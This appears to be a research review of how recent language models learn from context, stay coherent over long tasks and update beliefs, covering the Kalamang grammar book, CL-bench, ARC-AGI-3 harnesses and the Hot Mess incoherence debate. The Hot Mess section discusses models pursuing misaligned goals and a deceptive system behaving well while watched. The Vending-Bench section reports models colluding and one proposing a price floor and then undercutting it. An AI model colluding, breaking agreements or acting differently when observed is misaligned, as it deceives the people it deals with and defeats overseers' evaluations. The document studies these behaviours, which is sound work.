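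In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book helped the model translate. They gave the book's translated examples and its explanations separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model. The scores below use chrF++, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

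| In the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No materials | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The model translated into English as well with only the book's examples as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues added word-by-word analyses to the examples. The explanations made up over four-fifths of the text but helped less than a word list one-ninth their length. The model learned from the book mostly by matching words and sentences, and showed little sign that it could apply a rule such as "the object takes this ending".

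*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) disputes the general conclusion. Its experiments used artificial languages, each defined by a formal grammar included in the prompt. Some models could translate using a very small grammar of a few hundred words, but performance fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand words that a human language needs. The two results are reasonably consistent if models can apply written rules, but not reliably when the grammar is as large as a human language's.

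Current scores are hard to interpret without a new baseline. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) states that even frontier models cannot translate Kalamang unaided, but the scores it cites are from 2024. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, shows average scores on low-resource languages rising from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive releases, with the best recent models at about 0.74. These scores are not for Kalamang, but they show that a newer model might translate better with the grammar book partly because it was already better without it. Developers have also begun to train the skill of using such material directly. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) rewards models for using a supplied grammar on languages they weren't trained on. Researchers separately dispute whether such training adds an ability or brings out an existing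 one.

### CL-bench

Most work that depends on unfamiliar material resembles reading a manual more than sorting reviews. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University introduced CL-bench in February 2026. It has 500 bodies of such material, called contexts, with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 marking criteria. A context might contain the laws and precedents of an invented country, the rules of a new game, the manual for a product, or measurements of electrons in a magnetic field. Inputs average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000. About half the tasks build on the answers to earlier ones.

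To keep CL-bench's answers out of the models' training data, specialists invented material, altered real historical events or scientific definitions, for example, or chose obscure and very recent sources. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. When Dou and colleagues withheld the contexts, the model they tested solved under 1% of the tasks. Almost all of a model's score therefore depends on the context it has just read.

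The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. The last two columns of the table give the share of a model's failures in which it overlooked something in the context and the share in which it used something in the context wrongly. One failure can count in both.

| Model | Tasks solved | Overlooked context | Misused context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
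| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 59.7% | 65.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 58.8% | 65.8% |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2% | 60.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 66.3% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% |

Better models mostly overlooked less, but they were no better at correctly using what they had noticed. In one task, a user wanted an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and demanded a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused the command, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual required, and it never filled in the drone's number or the destination.

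Tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working inside a simulation were hardest, with an average score of 11.8%. Longer inputs lowered every model's score. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only a little, from 21.2% to 23.7%. GPT-5.2, though newer, scored 5.6 points lower than GPT-5.1, a gap far wider than the variation between repeated runs.

The scores look low partly because the marking is again all-or-nothing. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and the average task has 16.6 of them. A model that met each criterion independently 90% of the time would solve only about 17% of such tasks, so a model could learn most of what is in a context and still solve few tasks. Some criteria also concern layout, and 33% to 46% of failures involved a formatting error, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure to learn.

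GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, which could have favoured its own. Dou and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max, and the verdicts agreed more than 90% of the time.

All ten models date from 2025, and several generations have appeared since, so the 23.7% figure reflects the state of models at the end of that year. A related test from July 2026 gives a rough indication of later progress. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that can read images on 3,443 questions, using material such as maps, charts and financial reports. The best overall score was 0.2847 out of 1. One model led both at finding evidence and at acquiring new rules, while another led at applying new facts. Only 96 of the questions come from CL-bench, so the two scores don't establish a trend.

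### Learning a game by playing it

The tests so far supply the material to learn from, but ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, makes the model find it. The model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every game. The score reflects how many actions the model needs compared with human players, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

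When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software through which a model plays) and 99.9% with another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two harnesses differ in what they let the model keep during a game.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward the notes a model chooses to write, but not the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, found that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

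| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scores 62.7% under the Standard harness and 98.6% under the other. The weights are the same throughout, so the gap isn't evidence that one model learns better than another. The 62.7% measures how well Astra can both work out a game and write down what it will need later, while the figures near 99% measure how well it does when it can build on its earlier reasoning. Effort matters a lot under the Standard harness and hardly at all under the other, perhaps because much of the effort under the Standard harness goes into recovering what the model had already worked out.

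TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, to mixing the two harnesses. The fair comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large gain. Sol's score on the public games in OpenAI's own test also rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning. That is still far below Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter, although Astra's come from a different, partly private set of games. Better memory therefore explains some of the rise during 2026, but probably not most of it.

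However, Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, later reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This figure is self-reported. If it holds up under the official test conditions, two models that were 32 points apart under the Standard harness would be indistinguishable under more generous harnesses.

The number of actions a model takes is a better measure of learning than its final score, because it shows how much experience the model needed. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. Its notes contain recognisable rules and plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", in a shorthand it made up while playing. When it had access to a programming tool, it wrote a small program for one maze game that checked its predictions against what happened. These results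 are good evidence that Astra works out how the games behave. However, the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so a model may find it much harder to learn how an office or a laboratory works.

### Why a final score does not measure learning

GPT-3 could answer most TriviaQA questions without examples, so the examples can account for only the few points it gained when given them. Comparing such gains between two models also requires care when their scores without examples differ.

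Suppose that examples raise model A from 20% to 50% and model B from 60% to 80%. A has gained 30 points and B only 20. But B had just 40 points left to gain and took half of them, while A took 30 of a possible 80. The normalised gain expresses this as

gain = (score with examples − score without) / (100% − score without),

which gives 0.375 for A and 0.50 for B. A third measure, the odds of a right answer, favours A again. Its odds go from 0.25 (4 to 1 against) to 1 (even), a fourfold rise, while B's go from 1.5 to 4, a rise of about 2.7 times. None of these is the true measure of learning. If two models start far apart, a claim that one learns better should say which measure it uses, and it is much stronger if the measures agree.

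Two scores also hide how quickly the learning happened. Here are invented results for A and for model C, which starts and finishes in the same place:

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 35% | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| Model C | 20% | 21% | 24% | 36% | 50% |

Model A gets most of its improvement from the first four examples, while Model C needs far more but may still be improving at 64. Comparisons are more informative when they report performance at every number of examples tested, starting with a control that gives the model the same questions without the material. Without this control, a new model that could already answer the questions looks like a fast learner. A second control with scrambled labels helps separate learning a new task from recognizing a familiar one, as in the experiments of Pan and colleagues.

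For classification tasks, the curve takes little compute to measure. Kossen and colleagues put many examples in one long prompt and recorded the probability the model gave to each example's label, which gave them a prediction after no examples, after one, after two and so on. The probabilities often kept improving after accuracy had levelled off, so both are worth recording. They also found that later examples in the prompt influenced predictions more than earlier ones, which is a reason to average over several orders.

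CL-bench has the no-context control but no learning curve. The Kalamang results have a baseline, but the model tested is now two years old. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, but what a model can remember depends on the harness. None yet compares full learning curves for a 2026 model with those of an older one.

### Learning that lasts

A model retains what it learns from a prompt only while that prompt is in its context. If someone teaches a model Kalamang in one conversation and opens a new one, the model starts again from the same weights. A developer can help by saving notes and inserting them into the next prompt, but the model has to learn from them again each time, and they take up space that other material could use.

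Changing a model's weights makes what it learns last, and can achieve things that examples in a prompt do not. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested whether a model could judge if a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly, but fine-tuning did much better. Dou and colleagues point out the drawbacks of the cost of training and the risk that a model forgets things it used to know.

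*SIEVE* (2026) describes a way of moving the content of a text into a model's weights. One of its trials uses a 50,000-token version of the Kalamang grammar, split into groups of word translations, single rules and example sentences. This suggests a simple test of lasting learning. Testers could train one copy of a model on the grammar, leave another copy unchanged, and have both translate in a new session without the grammar. If the trained copy does better, it has retained some of what it learned. Comparing it with a third copy that has the grammar in its prompt would show how much it failed to retain. Testers should also repeat some older, unrelated tests to check whether the training made the model worse at other tasks.

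## Do recent models stay coherent over long texts and long tasks?

People who use current models rarely see them repeat and contradict themselves over longer passages, as GPT-3 did, but measurements of this improvement are limited. Tests of coherent text tend to use stories of a few hundred words. The best-known study of coherence in long tasks compares separate attempts with each other rather than testing whether a single attempt stays on course.

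### Telling stories and spotting contradictions

*Narrative coherence in neural language models* (Acciai, Guerrisi and colleagues, 2025) scored stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a scheme psychologists use for people's accounts of their own lives. A rater gives 0 to 3 points each for context (whether the teller says where and when things happened), chronology (whether a listener could put the events in order) and theme (whether the teller develops the point of the story and brings it to some resolution). The models played people aged 3 to 52 talking to a therapist, who asked for about 300 words on an important recent event. Each model wrote 2,010 stories.

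Scoring by hand is slow because a psychologist has to read each story at least three times, so psychologists scored only a preliminary set of 192 stories. Acciai and colleagues used 80% of these to train a copy of GPT-3.5 to grade the stories psychologists hadn't scored. The human scores in the table come from an earlier study.

| | Context | Chronology | Theme | Total (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
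| GPT-3.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| People | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on every part of the scale. Both scored below people on chronology, which is arguably closest to what most readers mean by a coherent story. The grader is a weak point, since it is a tuned version of one of the two models being tested. Acciai and colleagues set aside a fifth of the hand-scored stories to check it, but they don't report how closely its scores matched the psychologists' scores. If the grader gives higher scores for some habit of GPT-4's prose that a psychologist would ignore, part of the gap between the models is spurious.

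The averages also hide a difference in how scores change with age. People tell more coherent stories from adolescence on, until their scores drop after about 50, but the models scored highest when they played children. GPT-3.5's total fell from 5.5 as a child to 3.1 as a 52-year-old, and GPT-4's from 6.3 to 5.5. In one example, GPT-4 plays a four-year-old who recounts her birthday in perfect order, from the pancakes at breakfast to the cake and presents. So how closely the models match the human average depends partly on which ages the researchers asked them to play.

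Keeping a text consistent also requires noticing when something contradicts an earlier passage. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychological research on reading. The two stories in each pair are almost identical. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries in both stories, but she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in one and has never worried about her diet in the other. Six open models rated the coherence of every story from 1 to 7, under 30 variations of the prompt.

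The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to detect whether the story contained a contradiction. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Rating, coherent stories | Rating, contradictory stories | Probe accuracy at the contradiction | Probe accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 85% | 67% |
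| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 94% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 80% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 96% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 6.17 | 5.00 | 84% | 63% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, reasoning | 6.17 | 5.97 | 85% | 60% |

Every model's average rating for the contradictory stories was above the neutral point of 4, and most models rated them nearly as high as the coherent ones. Yet the probes could usually distinguish the two kinds of story at the sentence about the cheeseburger. Their accuracy dropped by the end of the story, most of all in the smaller models. The information may fade as a model processes more text, or it may remain at the earlier sentence, where later parts of the network can still use it. The second probe would miss it there because it used only the final token.

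The probes may not have been detecting contradiction. de Langis and colleagues tried a third version of the stories, in which an added passage resolves the conflict. Joan met Mary at a party and confused her with another guest, who is the vegetarian. The cheeseburger is still unexpected after the talk of health food, but it no longer contradicts anything. Probes distinguished this version from the contradictory one only 41% to 64% of the time, even at each network's best layer. Their earlier success may therefore reflect how unexpected the sentence was. The models also detected conflicts with a setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert, more easily than conflicts with a character's traits, perhaps because texts usually describe deserts as dry, but Mary's diet is specific to this story.

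Letting a model reason before it answered did not reliably help. One reasoning model flagged as odd that a character called Bill exercised before and after his walks, which contradicts nothing in the story. The closest comparison between generations is Qwen2.5 7B against Qwen3 8B. The accuracy with which their ratings separated coherent from contradictory stories rose only from 72% to 74%, even though the average gap between the ratings of the two kinds of story grew from 0.02 to 1.17 points. All six models are small or old by the standards of 2026, and none is a commercial frontier model, because the researchers needed access to the models' internal activity.

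Derek James's *Socks Before Shoes* (2026) compares generations of models on a narrower skill, keeping track of physical actions. James had noticed that early models wrote scenes in which a character took off his socks before his shoes, or took off the same shirt twice. He gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models six prompts, three times each. One asked for a scene that accounts for every item of clothing as a man comes home wearing a belt, a tucked-in shirt, dress shoes and so on, and changes into pyjamas. Others asked for a description of changing a tyre or repainting a bedroom. James then counted the actions that were out of order or repeated.

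Newer models generally made fewer such mistakes. GPT-3.5-turbo made the most, and only Claude Fable 5 made none. The trend is plausible, and the test wasn't trivially easy, since every prompt led to mistakes by several models. But the test was small. A model that makes a mistake in 15% of its scenes would write 18 scenes without any about one time in twenty, so a clean record doesn't prove that the problem is gone. James counted the mistakes himself and doesn't mention hiding which model had written which scene. The procedures were also familiar, and a scene about changing a tyre is far shorter than a novel, in which a character's injured left hand has to stay the left one for 300 pages.

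### Failing the same way or differently each time

A coding agent that fails to fix a bug in ten separate attempts might make the same wrong repair every time, or ten different ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which of these is more common, because they think the difference matters for safety. A very capable system that consistently pursues the wrong goal could do great harm on purpose, while one that fails in inconsistent ways is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident.

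Their measure adapts a standard tool from statistics. They put the same question to a model many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. The variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the scattered part as a share of the whole:

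error-incoherence = variance / error.

The incoherence score runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model repeatedly. Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied only the examples in the prompt and the random sampling of answers, so their figures don't measure how results would vary between training runs.

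A question with two options shows how the measure behaves. Write the right answer as (1, 0), the wrong one as (0, 1), and let q be the share of attempts that are wrong. A wrong attempt has a squared error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2, and a right one has none, so the average error is 2q. The average answer is (1 − q, q), which gives a squared bias of q² + q² = 2q². What remains is the variance, 2q − 2q² = 2q(1 − q). Dividing by the error leaves

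error-incoherence = 1 − q.

| Wrong attempts | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.95 |

On a single question, then, error-incoherence rises as mistakes become rarer. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95, and one that is wrong 90% of the time scores 0.10. Yet most people would call the first model more reliable, and it also gives the same answer more often.

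Hägele and colleagues don't average this ratio over questions. They add up the variance on all questions and divide by the total error. For two-option questions, that comes to

error-incoherence = 1 − (sum of q²) / (sum of q),

and the result depends on how the errors are spread. Imagine a test of ten questions, with two hard ones that a model always gets wrong and eight on which it fails a quarter of the time. One successor improves only on the eight, and another only on the two:

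| | Wrong on the 2 hard questions | Wrong on the other 8 | Wrong overall | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 25% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Successor A | 100% | 5% | 24% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Successor B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

Successors A and B are almost equally accurate, and both are clearly better than the original. Error-incoherence more than halves for A but doubles for B, only because B now sometimes gets the two hard questions right. B is no more erratic on the eight questions it could already mostly answer.

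### What Hägele and colleagues found

They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from the 2022 emergence graphs, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For these two, they gave the model each question with ten sets of worked examples and sampled three answers per set. On SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software, they recorded which tests each repair passed. They also asked safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

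For the multiple-choice questions, the main results measure error using the logarithms of probabilities instead of squared error. Bias and variance still add up to the total error, and the researchers report similar results with squared error. They asked the frontier models for a probability for each option, so a model could express doubt. If a model answers 50% for each of two options every time, its answers don't vary, so all its error counts as bias, even though it doesn't favour the wrong option. An error in the answer key would have a similar effect, because a model that always gave the correct answer would be marked wrong every time.

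The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with length in all of the main tests. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took on SWE-bench. On some safety questions with no single correct answer, they could measure only how much the answers varied, and that variation mostly rose with length too. In the most striking example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection in almost every sample, though the researchers picked the question because its answers varied so much. Whether a model's values are consistent with each other is a separate question.

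Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole trend, even though questions that take longer are usually harder. The researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, while accuracy was about the same in both groups. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, because an attempt may go wrong first and then run long.

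Two further results suggest that length itself doesn't cause the incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They also averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same question. As theory predicts, averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For the two-option question with q = 20%, the squared bias is 0.08 and the variance is 0.32. Averaging eight answers reduces the variance to 0.04 and error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.33. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its actions this way, for example after it has sent an email or deleted a file.

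The results on model size are more mixed. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights and grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Error fell with model size in every group. Error-incoherence also fell on the easiest questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose, and the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but for Llama 3 error-incoherence did not rise even on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

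This split may simply be an effect of pooling results across questions. On hard questions, a larger model may sometimes answer correctly where a smaller one was always wrong, as Successor B does, which raises the ratio. On easy questions, the remaining errors may mostly be ones the model makes on every attempt, as with Successor A, so the ratio falls. Consistent with this explanation, Hägele and colleagues found that bias shrank faster than variance on the hardest questions as models grew. We would need the distribution of errors across individual questions to tell whether anything else contributes.

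The researchers also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the target, but bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers took this to suggest that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

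None of this compares old models with new ones. Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models date from 2025, and the experiments on size compare versions within a family. Error-incoherence is also a poor measure of whether a single attempt stays coherent. An agent that forgets its goal after three hours, the same way every time, would have an error-incoherence of zero. Another agent might follow a sensible plan to the end on every run but choose a different plan each time, and score high because of where it occasionally fails.

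### Does *The Hot Mess of AI* overstate its case?

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objected first to the name of the paper's measure. The early version of the paper called it "incoherence", which most readers take to mean muddled or self-defeating behaviour. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model hardly ever fails and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively, but it counts as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. A rock, or a broken program that always prints the same answer, counts as perfectly coherent because its output never varies.

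The worked example above supports him on this point. A high ratio describes the failures that remain but doesn't measure how many there are. This also answers a commenter who asked how models could be growing less coherent while developers compete on METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. A model can complete much longer tasks than its predecessor and still have a larger share of scattered errors among its few failures.

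RobertM also thought the paper's summary stressed the results on size selectively. In his reading, coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and some of the exceptions looked like noise. He first put this more strongly, but toned it down after a commenter, David Johnston, pointed out counterexamples. He also argued that, among the small networks trained to imitate a search procedure, the smaller ones missed the target because they weren't able to reach it, not because they had the wrong goal. He was less critical of the finding about length, and said the paper could have honestly reported that alone.

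Hägele and colleagues infer from their experiments that future failures are more likely to resemble accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM's broader objection is that tests on today's models can't support such a claim about far more capable systems, particularly if a deceptive system behaves well while people are measuring it.

Johnston defended part of the inference, arguing that a competent system with a wrong goal should usually fail in a consistent direction, because it can pursue that goal effectively. If capable models instead fail in scattered ways, that is some evidence against their being powerful optimisers with bad objectives. But even he thought a well-calibrated summary would call the evidence "extremely weak". Another commenter pointed out that competent behaviour isn't always consistent. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to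 randomise, so a perfect player's losses would vary from one game to the next.

Others dispute what the trend with length means. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) argues that the main experiment, which sorts questions by reasoning length, does not provide enough evidence to settle the conclusion. Comparing attempts at the same question addresses part of this objection, but does not rule out the possibility that models reason longer when they are already having difficulty. A commenter on RobertM's post called the trend obvious because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are random. This is an overstatement, because a model can choose the same tempting wrong answer to a hard question every time, and on a single question a higher error rate lowers error-incoherence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) accepts the finding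 but objects that one number combines failures with different causes, which would need different remedies.

The researchers conceded some of this. One of them replied to RobertM that "coherence" had caused confusion and that a more precise name would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency". The researcher added that the team hadn't studied how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within one attempt are related. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's last author, admitted that parts of the February 2026 blog post announcing the work were "sloppy" and took the blame. According to the updated post, the measure leaves out both the overall level of error and the consistency of successful attempts.

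*The Hot Mess of AI* now uses the term "error-incoherence", both in the paper and in the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The revised abstract still says that the results suggest a future in which AI systems sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments give decent evidence that 2025 models fail less predictably on longer attempts, but it is still a guess that much more capable systems will fail the same way.

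### Carrying out a long task

Small differences in per-step reliability greatly affect whether an agent completes a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and it can't repair mistakes. It then completes H steps with probability p^H, the same formula that can produce a jump in exact-match scores. At 99% per step, it finishes about half of 69-step tasks, and raising that to 99.9% lets it finish the same share of 693-step tasks. A test of single steps would show this tenfold increase in task length as a gain of less than one percentage point.

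Real steps aren't independent, partly because an agent's earlier mistakes stay in its context and can mislead it. Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which Hägele and colleagues cite as evidence that larger models do better at long tasks. A hypothetical agent might err on 1% of steps until its first mistake and 5% afterward. Over 100 steps, it would have a 37% chance of making no errors, the same as if mistakes had no after-effects. But its average number of errors would rise from 1 to about 2.5, and its average error rate would reach about 3.5% by the last few steps. Someone who looked only at the average error rate would conclude that the agent gets worse as tasks grow longer, even though an agent that has made no mistakes is as reliable at step 95 as at step 5.

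The two senses of coherence also diverge here. An agent that keeps building on its own first mistake makes closely related errors within one attempt. If the first mistake differs from run to run, its failures also vary between attempts, so its error-incoherence would also be high. Better recovery from mistakes would help with both, and a model can improve at recovery without becoming more accurate when its record contains no earlier mistakes.

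Vending-Bench 2, built by the AI-testing company Andon Labs, tests long execution in a more realistic setting, with a model running a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a results page from the research institute Epoch AI, the model manages stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, some of them adversarial, and a run takes many millions of tokens. The score averages five runs. A model that loses track of an order or pays for goods that never arrive ends the year with less money.

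Scores on the benchmark have not risen with every release. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (Andon Labs, May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs also judged Opus 4.8 to be better aligned than earlier Claude models, so some of the drop in income could reflect more restraint in how it did business rather than a loss of coherence.

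Profit depends on business sense as well as coherence. When the benchmark was new, Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, far more than any model was earning, and said that a top score also required analytical skills that models did not yet show. A model could keep flawless records for 365 days and still earn little because it never identified the best-selling drinks.

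The latest published figures don't extend the series either, because they come from a different version of the test. The models ran competing machines on the same street and could email each other under pseudonyms, so their balances aren't comparable with those earned alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. It may have lost track of its own proposal or meant to undercut its competitors all along, and the final balance would look the same in either case.

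## Are recent models' beliefs and preferences more consistent?

Researchers test whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent by asking it many related questions in separate conversations and comparing the answers. This is a more direct test than the final balance of a simulated vending business, which can't show whether the model's choices were consistent with each other. In studies from 2025, larger models gave more consistent answers about both beliefs and preferences. But in June 2026, researchers who used a harder test of preferences found a lot of inconsistency in newer models, and consistency didn't steadily improve with size.

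### Updating beliefs by the right amount

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a belief. For two rival hypotheses, it takes this form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of one hypothesis over another after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, checked whether the probabilities that base models give to pieces of text obey this rule.

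In one example, they measured the probability that a model gives to "Jane Austen" and to "William Shakespeare" after the words "My favourite author is". They did this once with no other clue (the prior) and once after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" (the posterior). In a third text, the favourite author came first, and they measured the probability of the words "social observers" (the likelihood). Each measurement came from a separate conversation, so the model could not make its answers agree by looking back at earlier ones.

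Here is one update with invented numbers. A model first gives Austen 20% and Shakespeare 40%, so the odds on Austen are 0.5. It gives "social observers" a probability of 0.6% if the favourite author is Austen and 0.1% if it is Shakespeare, a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds on Austen should therefore rise to 3. Suppose that the model, after reading the sentence, gives both authors 30%. The odds have risen only to 1. In logarithms, which Imran and colleagues use because they turn the multiplication into addition:

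expected update = ln 6 ≈ 1.79

observed update = ln 1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

The model moved in the right direction, but by less than 40% of the right amount.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates. Imran and colleagues calculated it over 6,460 combinations, each containing two possible answers, a piece of evidence and an opening passage. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each of five families. "Size of update" is the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones, and would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

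| Family | Weights (billions) | Coefficient | Size of update | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
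| Qwen2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

The coefficient rose with size in every family, except between the two largest GPT-2 models. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of weights was 0.906. Newer models did not always do better than older ones of about the same size. The small Llama 3 model from 2024 beat the larger GPT-2 model from 2019, but the small Falcon 3 model, also from 2024, matched it.

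Models with a higher coefficient also scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, four of the six benchmarks tested. The correlations with the other two, a test of instruction-following and a test of multi-step reasoning, were positive but not statistically significant. Since larger models tend to have both higher coefficients and higher benchmark scores, these correlations don't show that consistent updating helps a model answer exam questions.

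All the models updated too little. Even the best one in the table made updates less than half as large as they should have been, and about a quarter of its updates went in the wrong direction. A correlation doesn't measure whether updates are too small. A model whose every update was exactly 39% of the right size would have a perfect coefficient of 1, but would still be at even odds where it should be at three to one.

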